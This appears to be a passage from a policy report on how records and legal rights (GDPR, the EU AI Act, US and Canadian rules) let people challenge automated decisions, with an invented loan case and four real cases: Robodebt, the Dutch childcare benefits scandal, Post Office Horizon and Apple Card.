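The GDPR applies now, whether or not a system counts as high-risk. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove it, and Article 30 requires organisations to keep a register of how they process personal data. The register lists each activity's purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, any transfers abroad, and, where possible, the planned time limits for deletion and the security measures. Smaller organisations have a limited exemption. The data protection authority can demand the register, but the people whose data it describes have no general right to see it.

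The register describes activities, so it would contain nothing about Ms A's refusal. It would help Mr B more. If the lender's register listed the device counts under fraud prevention and an inspector found the same column in loans-v3, the inspector would have good evidence that the lender had changed the counts' purpose without updating its records.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that companies and regulators argued over for years.

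### The ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of that argument. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency claimed that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

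The agency disclosed a score that suggested CK had very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over ten euros a month. It explained that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the existing explanation good enough, so CK went to court again.

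The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice chose a less technical standard. CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is much like the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed.

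The words "actually applied" would help Ms A. The committee's policy was to refuse applicants above 10 percent, but the software refused her at 8, so the lender couldn't answer her by sending that policy. But an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might still not reveal the typing error.

The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the supposedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

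This prevents a company from deciding alone what it may keep secret. But CK still has to rely on officials to check the explanation, and they may not have the skills to examine a scoring model. The Court didn't require the agency to give her everything on the expert's list, although the Vienna court had seen clear signs that the agency's information was false. The process is also slow. The Court ruled more than five years after CK had won in 2019, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

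### When the vendor has the evidence

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when the deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender would still have to do this if an underwriter had clicked to confirm the decision. Article 86 hasn't been postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

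If the lender had bought its credit model from a vendor, the lender would owe Ms A the explanation, but the vendor would hold most of the evidence. The vendor writes the technical documentation and keeps it for the authorities. The lender gets instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits, and include details of the training data only "when appropriate". From these instructions, the lender could tell Ms A what the model was for and how often it was wrong, but perhaps not why it gave her 9.1.

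The 2026 regulation strengthened some duties to share evidence between companies in the supply chain. For example, a bank that adapts a general chatbot to assess borrowers becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give the bank access for testing. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide. Companies that break either duty can be fined.

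The original provider can avoid the first duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. More importantly, neither duty covers a lender that buys a finished credit model and uses it as intended. That lender has to negotiate for the evidence in its contract, and a small lender may have little leverage with a big vendor.

Data protection law closes the gap in one common situation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Court was concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since the agency hadn't refused the loan and the lender generally didn't know how the score was calculated. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet. The ruling wouldn't apply to a vendor that only sold software,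 because the lender would then calculate the scores itself.

### Scores that a school district couldn't check

A dispute in Texas shows that even an organization that uses a score can be denied the details of how it is calculated. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by their students' test results. The software company SAS used a system called EVAAS to turn those results into a score estimating each teacher's effect on students' progress. SAS treated the equations and code as trade secrets and didn't share them with the district. The district wanted most teachers with low scores to leave, yet it didn't check the scores or hire anyone else to check them.

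The teachers' union and several teachers sued. During the case, their expert saw much more of the code than an ordinary teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score.

In May 2017 a federal judge rejected some of the teachers' constitutional claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them due process, the fair procedure a public employer must follow before taking away a protected job. The judge didn't think the teachers were entitled to SAS's trade secrets, and wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the right remedy was to overturn the agency's policy and leave the secrets alone. The parties settled that October, and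 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores that nobody could verify.

The European ruling lets a company keep using a secret formula if an official can inspect it. The Houston judge's reasoning would make a buyer stop using a score it can't justify. That gives buyers a much stronger reason to ask for evidence before they sign a contract, and it doesn't depend on officials who understand the code. But the reasoning relied on a constitutional protection for public employees that a private lender's customers don't have, and the case settled before a trial could test it.

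### Lenders and governments in North America

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to secure access to proprietary software when they buy it. The directive covers systems that make decisions about people or assist the officials who do. A department must obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software it uses, and the government must retain the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case. The department must also publish an assessment of the system's likely impact, document its decisions and explain them to the people affected. Under such a rule, Houston's school district would have had the right to test EVAAS before dismissing anyone. The directive doesn't cover provinces, cities or private companies.

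Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models from vendors, and to document them for as long as they are in use. These expectations are set out in Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The supervisor can examine the records, but the guideline does not give people who are refused a loan the right to see them.

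American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements a 1974 law against credit discrimination, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender then has to keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months, or longer if it learns of an investigation.

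If the refusal relied on a credit bureau's file, another law requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy. If Ms A lived in the United States, she would therefore have a good chance of discovering the stranger's phone bill, and her March records would still exist in November. The typing error would probably stay hidden, because "too much debt" could be a true reason at either threshold and Regulation B does not require the lender to keep the model or its training data.

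California's privacy regulator adopted broader rules in 2025, with duties on automated decisions starting on 1 January 2027. They cover important decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business must tell people before it uses automated technology to make such a decision and, on request, explain the technology's logic and the result in their case. People can often opt out. But the rules apply only when the technology fully or substantially replaces human judgement, and businesses can withhold trade secrets. Much of the data that banks hold about borrowers is also exempt because federal financial privacy law covers it.

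California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, are simpler. They are also more useful in one way, because employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which gives a rejected applicant time to find a lawyer.

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a less strict one before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It applies to technology that materially influences "consequential" decisions about people. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision in plain language, explain the technology's role and tell the person how to request technical details, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major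 AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that deployers must keep records for three years.

Colorado's new law keeps the duties to record and explain, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that it no longer includes a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main duty about outcomes. People can correct wrong data and sometimes get a human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decision-making, and that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, so someone who never receives an explanation can't sue under it.

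| Rule | Main records | How long | Who can obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation (December 2027 for credit) | Design, data and tests | 10 years | Authorities |
| EU AI Act, logs (December 2027 for credit) | Events the system records automatically | At least 6 months; financial institutions follow financial law | Authorities |
| GDPR, Article 30 | Purposes and kinds of data | No fixed period | Data protection authority |
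| US Regulation B | Application, information used and notice of refusal | 25 months | Federal agencies; the applicant gets the reasons |
| California's employment rules | Data from automated decision systems | 4 years | The state's civil rights agency, and courts in a dispute |
| Colorado (January 2027) | Records of compliance | 3 years | Attorney General; the person gets an explanation |
| Canada's federal directive | Impact assessment, decisions and software versions | Government record-keeping rules | The public sees the assessment; auditors and courts can have the system tested |
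| Canada's Guideline E-23 (May 2027) | Inventory and documentation of models | Set by each institution | The banking supervisor |

In most rows, the authority can obtain much more information than the person the decision is about. This is reasonable for training data that contains other people's financial details, but harder to defend for a threshold, which contains no personal data and can be stated in one line of a letter.

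### Ms A's refusal under EU law

Suppose the lender is in an EU country, refused Ms A in March 2026 and received her complaint that November. The AI Act's duties for credit models don't yet apply, so she depends mainly on the GDPR. She can ask for her personal data, and the lender normally has a month to reply. It should send her the details from her application, her score of 9.1 and the March copy of her bureau file, if it still has one. If the file contains a stranger's phone bill, she can have it corrected. These rights apply whether or not the decision was automated.

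To be sure of getting an explanation of the scoring, Ms A has to show that Article 22 applies, and the lender will probably reply that an underwriter made the decision. The best evidence against this would be the log entry showing that the underwriter confirmed the refusal two seconds after the score appeared. Ms A may need that entry to establish her right to an explanation, but the lender has the log and she may have no easy way to get it.

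A revised EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision.

The data protection authority can obtain far more than Ms A can. The GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work, which could include the log, the configuration, the training data and anything the lender calls a trade secret. With the log, it could decide whether the underwriter had really reviewed the case. It would also have a good chance of noticing the device counts, since one of its main concerns is why data is collected.

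It might still miss the wrong threshold unless it also asked for the committee's minutes. From December 2027, the authority enforcing the AI Act (for a bank, usually its financial supervisor) will be able to compare the logs with the technical documentation. The comparison would reveal the error if the documentation gives the approved threshold.

A court can go further, because it can question witnesses and, like the court in Vienna, appoint an expert. It can also inspect confidential documents and let Ms A see only some of them. But its power to make the lender produce documents depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts hearing claims for damages order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025. In many countries, Ms A's lawyer will have to specify which documents the lender should produce, and is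 unlikely to ask for the minutes of the January committee meeting without knowing that it took place.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have run out before Ms A complained, so the logs might no longer have existed. If nobody wrote down why the threshold was changed to 8, the inspector or judge would have to find the person who entered it and ask.

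## Whether records settled responsibility in four disputes

In the invented case of Ms A, the lender's committee wrote the 10 percent figure in its minutes. In a real dispute, the decisive document may be in another department's files or a vendor's, or it may be wrong. Disputes in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and New York are a harder test of the claim that records lead to accountability. In all four, people objected to what a computer system had produced about them, and an official body eventually got access to the records behind it.

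### Robodebt

Many Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually cover a whole year. Robodebt was a government scheme to compare the two and reclaim apparent overpayments. It went back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by Australia's banking regulator. The software spread the year's income evenly:

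assumed fortnightly income = income for the year ÷ 26

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed a benefit and truthfully reported no income. The software averaged the year's $26,000 over 26 fortnights, so it assumed an income of $1,000 in each, including the 13 when the person earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the software would calculate an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all. The person owed nothing but had to find payslips, possibly years old, to prove it.

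Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Officials had a written warning before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which ran benefit payments, proposed the scheme in a June 2014 minute that didn't identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers, who advised in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". Law Society Journal reports that the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time.

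A warning also reached the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a February 2015 minute, which said the proposal would need a change in the law. The papers that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it wouldn't. The inquiry concluded that Morrison had not asked why the advice had changed and had thereby allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding.

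The people with debts couldn't see any of this. Some appealed, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so the department could lose one case at a time without other claimants learning why. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft.

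A court case stopped the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato. Almost three years later, a new government set up the Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to demand documents and question witnesses. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the Commission heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

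The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Its evidence about who had known what was more useful. For example, it found that a later minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly cited figures on the accuracy of the debts "which he knew could not be right". Robert told reporters he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme, according to the Goulburn Post.

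The Commission could make recommendations and referrals, but it could not punish anyone. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that it made 57 recommendations and listed the people it referred for civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the public service's watchdog found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times in total, but it couldn't penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate six people the Commission had referred, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

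The documents did more for the victims. A 2020 settlement worth about $1.2 billion consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. Lawyers later used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

A log of the software's calculations would have contributed almost nothing to any of this. The division by 26 was correct every time, and a hash chain over all the results would have passed its check. The fault was the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Legal advice and ministerial papers contained the evidence that officials had reason to doubt that assumption.

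### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit towards the cost of childcare, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority pays the benefit. For years, when its staff suspected fraud, they stopped payments and demanded back whole years of benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. They chose which applications to examine partly by using a model's risk scores, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch.

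The first evidence came from outside the government. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet listing parents' second nationality. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost the benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin (Nextens describes both complaints). The nursery had in effect done an outcome test with a very small sample. It had found a suspicious pattern, but only the tax authority could explain it.

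The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) received a tip about dual nationality in April 2017 and later opened an investigation, according to its decision on the fine. Unlike the parents, it could require the tax authority to answer questions and produce documents, but it still didn't publish its report until July 2020. According to the headline of Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the tax authority had worked against the investigation.

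The report found three unlawful uses of nationality. The tax authority had kept the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, used nationality in the risk model, and used it when looking for organised fraud. According to Computable, the tax authority should have erased the dual-nationality data in January 2014. The regulator concluded that staff didn't need an applicant's nationality to decide a claim or fight fraud, because the right to the benefit depended on lawful residence.

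This established what data the system used, but not what happened to each parent. A mother who lost her benefit might have had a high score because of her nationality, her income or something else, and a member of staff then made the decision. Finding the cause would have required her score, that month's version of the model and the notes of whoever opened her file. Some parents who asked for their files got pages with nearly every line blacked out.

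The tax authority also had a document much like Australia's legal advice. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the memo didn't become public until 2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Palmen joined a later government in December 2024 as the junior minister responsible for compensating parents.

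The regulator fined the finance minister, as head of the tax authority, €2.75 million in December 2021. The responsible junior minister had already accepted its conclusions, as her letter to parliament shows (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021)). In 2022 the regulator imposed further fines of €3.7 million over a blacklist of people the tax authority suspected of fraud. A letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reports the regulator's conclusion that officials and ministers had been careless and negligent for years. In setting the amount, the regulator also counted earlier breaches, including poor logging at the tax authority's data department and poor checks on the logs, according to the Tweede Kamer. The tax authority therefore had weak records of who was viewing damaging information about hundreds of thousands of people.

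The fines were small for a tax authority and moved money from one part of the state to another. Compensation has been slow and far more expensive. From the end of 2020 the government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and more to those who could show greater losses. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on their full losses. Parents could receive the flat payment without proving how a model had affected them years earlier.

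### Horizon's accounts and the data behind them

Horizon is accounting software, so it made no decisions about anyone. It belongs here because the British Post Office treated its output as proof of what people had done. Fujitsu supplied the system, which recorded sales and cash at thousands of local branches. Most of these branches were run by sub-postmasters, who were self-employed and whom the Post Office held responsible for shortfalls. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's total:

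shortfall = what Horizon said should be there − what the sub-postmaster counted

Horizon's original record of a transaction could be wrong. In 2015 someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, the user kept pressing a key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short, although nobody had taken anything. Staff found the error in this case, but a sub-postmaster who couldn't explain such a gap might be told to pay it from savings, or might face a criminal charge.

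Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office brought such charges itself in England and Wales. It used Horizon's data to prove that money was missing and argued that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain the loss (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) counts more than 900 convictions. The branch accounts were what Chappidi and colleagues call records *from* a system, but the Post Office treated them as direct observations of the cash.

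Fujitsu held much better evidence. It kept an audit copy of branch transactions in more detail than the sub-postmaster could see on screen. The Post Office could order extracts, known as ARQ data (for "audit record query"), but its contract included only a limited number each year and it often prosecuted without them. Without the transactions, a defence expert could hardly find a duplicated entry. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to obtain and examine the ARQ data, and for failing to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults.

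ARQ data had problems too. In 2010 Fujitsu found that a fault in its extraction process could put duplicate transactions into the extracts. Its submissions to the public inquiry treated failings in ARQ data as a separate topic, alongside the Post Office's failings in disclosure (Fujitsu, 2024). Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, in which engineers described bugs and workarounds. That log might have helped a sub-postmaster with an unexplained loss more than the complete transaction history would, because it listed ways the history could be wrong.

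Remote access made even accurate-looking branch records hard to trust. For years the Post Office maintained that nobody could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. After 555 sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found in December 2019 that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data from outside the branch. In the older version of Horizon, some changes could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. The judge also found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the older version was not remotely robust.

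Because Fujitsu engineers could access branch accounts remotely, the prosecution was wrong to argue that a loss at a branch must be the work of someone there. This doesn't mean that the engineers caused most of the shortfalls, since ordinary bugs could do that without anyone touching the accounts. A hash chain under an outsider's control would have exposed later edits, but it wouldn't have helped at Dalmellington, where the log entries for four deliveries were false from the moment Horizon wrote them.

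Managers had several chances to find this out. In 2010 an executive wrote an internal report defending Horizon, and the Post Office did not commission an independent audit. At the inquiry, he agreed that "objective" meant based on facts and not feelings, and counsel suggested that his report was "none of those things" (Computer Weekly, *Post Office executive produced one sided report*). In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The people the witness had helped to convict didn't learn of that advice for another seven years. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

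In 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the remaining convictions, which was faster than having each sub-postmaster appeal. When the Post Office responded to the inquiry's first volume, it said that it and the government had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people (Railton, *We apologise unreservedly*). In 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, 2026).

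Individual responsibility is still mostly unsettled. The Post Office inquiry published its volume on suffering and compensation in July 2025 and left blame to the other five volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) explained that he had to warn everyone he intended to criticise and consider their replies, and that he would publish the five volumes together. They had not appeared by November 2026. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) predicts that the delay will push back any prosecutions. A professional disciplinary case against the Post Office's former general counsel had begun by June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

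### The presumption that the computer was right

English law once required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been working properly before a court could admit a document the computer had produced. Parliament repealed that rule with effect from 2000, and courts then presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the UK government explains. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

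The presumption has a practical benefit, because almost every criminal case now involves phones, cameras or bank records. If prosecutors had to prove that each device worked, defendants could delay trials over faults that nobody seriously suspects. A sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption in theory, but it did the most damage where defendants had the least access to contrary evidence. That evidence was in Fujitsu's error log and the ARQ data, and the Post Office decided whether to ask for the data and what to disclose.

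In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on reform (*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). In February 2026 the legal reform group JUSTICE backed an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The government favoured changing the rules of court procedure instead. When the House of Lords debated the amendment on 10 March, one peer complained that the government's approach left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

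The committee that writes the criminal procedure rules then put computer evidence on the agenda for its May meeting. The item proposed only rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility" (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *1 May 2026 agenda*, 2026). The committee's June amendments, most of which took effect in October, didn't change the part of the rules named in that item. They did add a note that a court may have to refuse a summons if a prosecutor fails to disclose information material to that decision (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, 2026). The note could restrain a private prosecutor at the start of a case, but it doesn't give a defendant the audit data. The presumption appears to be unchanged.

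### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him 20 times the credit limit it offered his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, used a statistical model to set terms within minutes. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference in limits. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

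The women couldn't see why the model had treated them differently. American lenders generally have to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they grant less of it. The state's financial regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, had much better access. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

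They used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how sex was related to outcomes among people who were alike in other recorded ways. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained. Each time, the bank could point to factors such as debts, missed payments or credit score, and the decision appeared to follow its policy. Spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

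This is the case where records did what their supporters promise. The bank had kept enough to reconstruct individual decisions, including some made more than a year earlier, and an outsider with legal powers checked individual cases and the overall pattern. The records also protected the bank, which would have struggled to answer a viral accusation with only a general assurance that its model was fair.

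The regulator's finding is still open to criticism, first for the comparison it chose. The regulator defined one kind of discrimination as a neutral policy that produces unequal results, but it compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. If women tend to have shorter credit histories because their husbands' names are on the mortgage, a model that rewards long histories will give women less credit, even though it treats women and men with the same history alike. That may well be lawful, since a lender can justify using a factor that predicts repayment. But the report doesn't give approval rates or average credit limits for all women and all men, so readers can't tell how large the overall difference was.

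It also gives no details of the regression, such as which factors the analysts held constant or how precise the estimates were, and it doesn't explain how they identified which applicants were women. Lenders generally may not ask for a credit card applicant's sex, so analysts often have to infer it from first names. Wrong guesses would make any gap look smaller. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, the lender approved 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women, and the analysts mislabelled a tenth of each group. They would measure approval rates of 59 percent and 51 percent, a gap of 8 points instead of 10. An error of that size wouldn't hide serious discrimination among 400,000 people, but an outside statistician would want to check it.

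The regulator cleared the bank, but wrote that credit scores can carry past discrimination into present decisions even when a lender obeys the law, and that its finding didn't show otherwise. It also criticised the bank's customer service, including a six-month wait before anyone could appeal their terms, which the bank dropped after the complaints. In 2020 the bank began giving some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying, much like the explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

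### Comparing the cases

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Horizon | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the key records exist? | Yes, in legal advice and ministers' papers | Yes, in the tax authority's files and risk model | Yes, mostly at Fujitsu | Yes, at the bank |
| Were they true? | The sums were right, but the assumption behind them was false | The files showed the use of nationality; suspicions about parents were often false | Branch accounts were sometimes false; the error log was a better guide | The regulator reported no falsehoods |
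| Who could compel them? | The Royal Commission, from 2022 | The data protection authority | Courts, and later the public inquiry | The state financial regulator |
| Could that body act? | It could recommend and refer | It could fine | Courts could quash convictions; the inquiry can't punish | It could enforce lending law |

Somebody had the key records in all four disputes, so missing records don't explain why three of them lasted so long. Five years passed between the Australian lawyers' warning and the end of averaging. The Dutch regulator took more than three years from the first tip to its report, and the High Court ruled on Horizon 19 years after the first prosecutions. The Apple Card investigation took 16 months.

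The obvious explanation is that New York had a permanent regulator with statisticians on its staff and a routine right to examine Goldman Sachs, whereas the British and Australian victims had to wait for a lawsuit or a political decision to hold an inquiry. A less flattering explanation is that Goldman Sachs, if it had broken no law, had little to hide and risked little by cooperating. The Dutch regulator also had legal powers, but it faced an organisation with a lot to lose. A single case of successful regulation is not enough to separate these explanations.

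Most of the documents that settled responsibility were written about the systems rather than generated by them. A technical log could have confirmed that Robodebt divided by 26 or that nationality was an input, but the Australian lawyers' advice and Palmen's memo showed that someone had warned the organisation. The approval entries that Ojewale and colleagues propose might have helped. If releasing Robodebt had required a named official to attach legal advice, the Department of Human Services would have had to look for some, and might have found the advice that the other department already had. An official determined to proceed could still have attached a more favourable opinion.

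The cases also differ in what people could do without the records. Houston's teachers never saw the full formula, but they won a settlement because nobody could verify their scores. A sub-postmaster who also lacked the records went to prison because the law presumed that the unverified system was right. Changing who has to prove that a system is reliable may therefore help people more than adding fields to a log they can't obtain.

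Robodebt alone disproves the claim that records are always enough, but four cases can't show how often records work. All four are famous, and three are famous because damaging documents eventually came out. A dispute that a clerk settles in a week by checking the file doesn't get a public inquiry, and neither does one in which the only copy of the file disappeared. The Post Office, for example, investigated a manager who had allegedly told staff to destroy material of interest to the Horizon inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*. The cases also all come from rich countries with independent courts and an active press, and two of the systems did arithmetic that a person could check by hand.

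Better evidence would come from comparing many similar complaints against organisations with good and bad record-keeping, and counting how many people got a correction and how long it took. These four cases suggest that such a study should also check whether people can sometimes get redress when the organisation's records are gone. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. When campaigners first raised its faults, the Post Office said it had no information about it, so they pieced together how it worked with help from people who came forward. The government agreed to pay compensation. Overturning the convictions has been harder. The Post Office opposed the first appeal to reach the Court of Appeal, in 2026, and the woman whose conviction was at issue had already died (Parallel Parliament).
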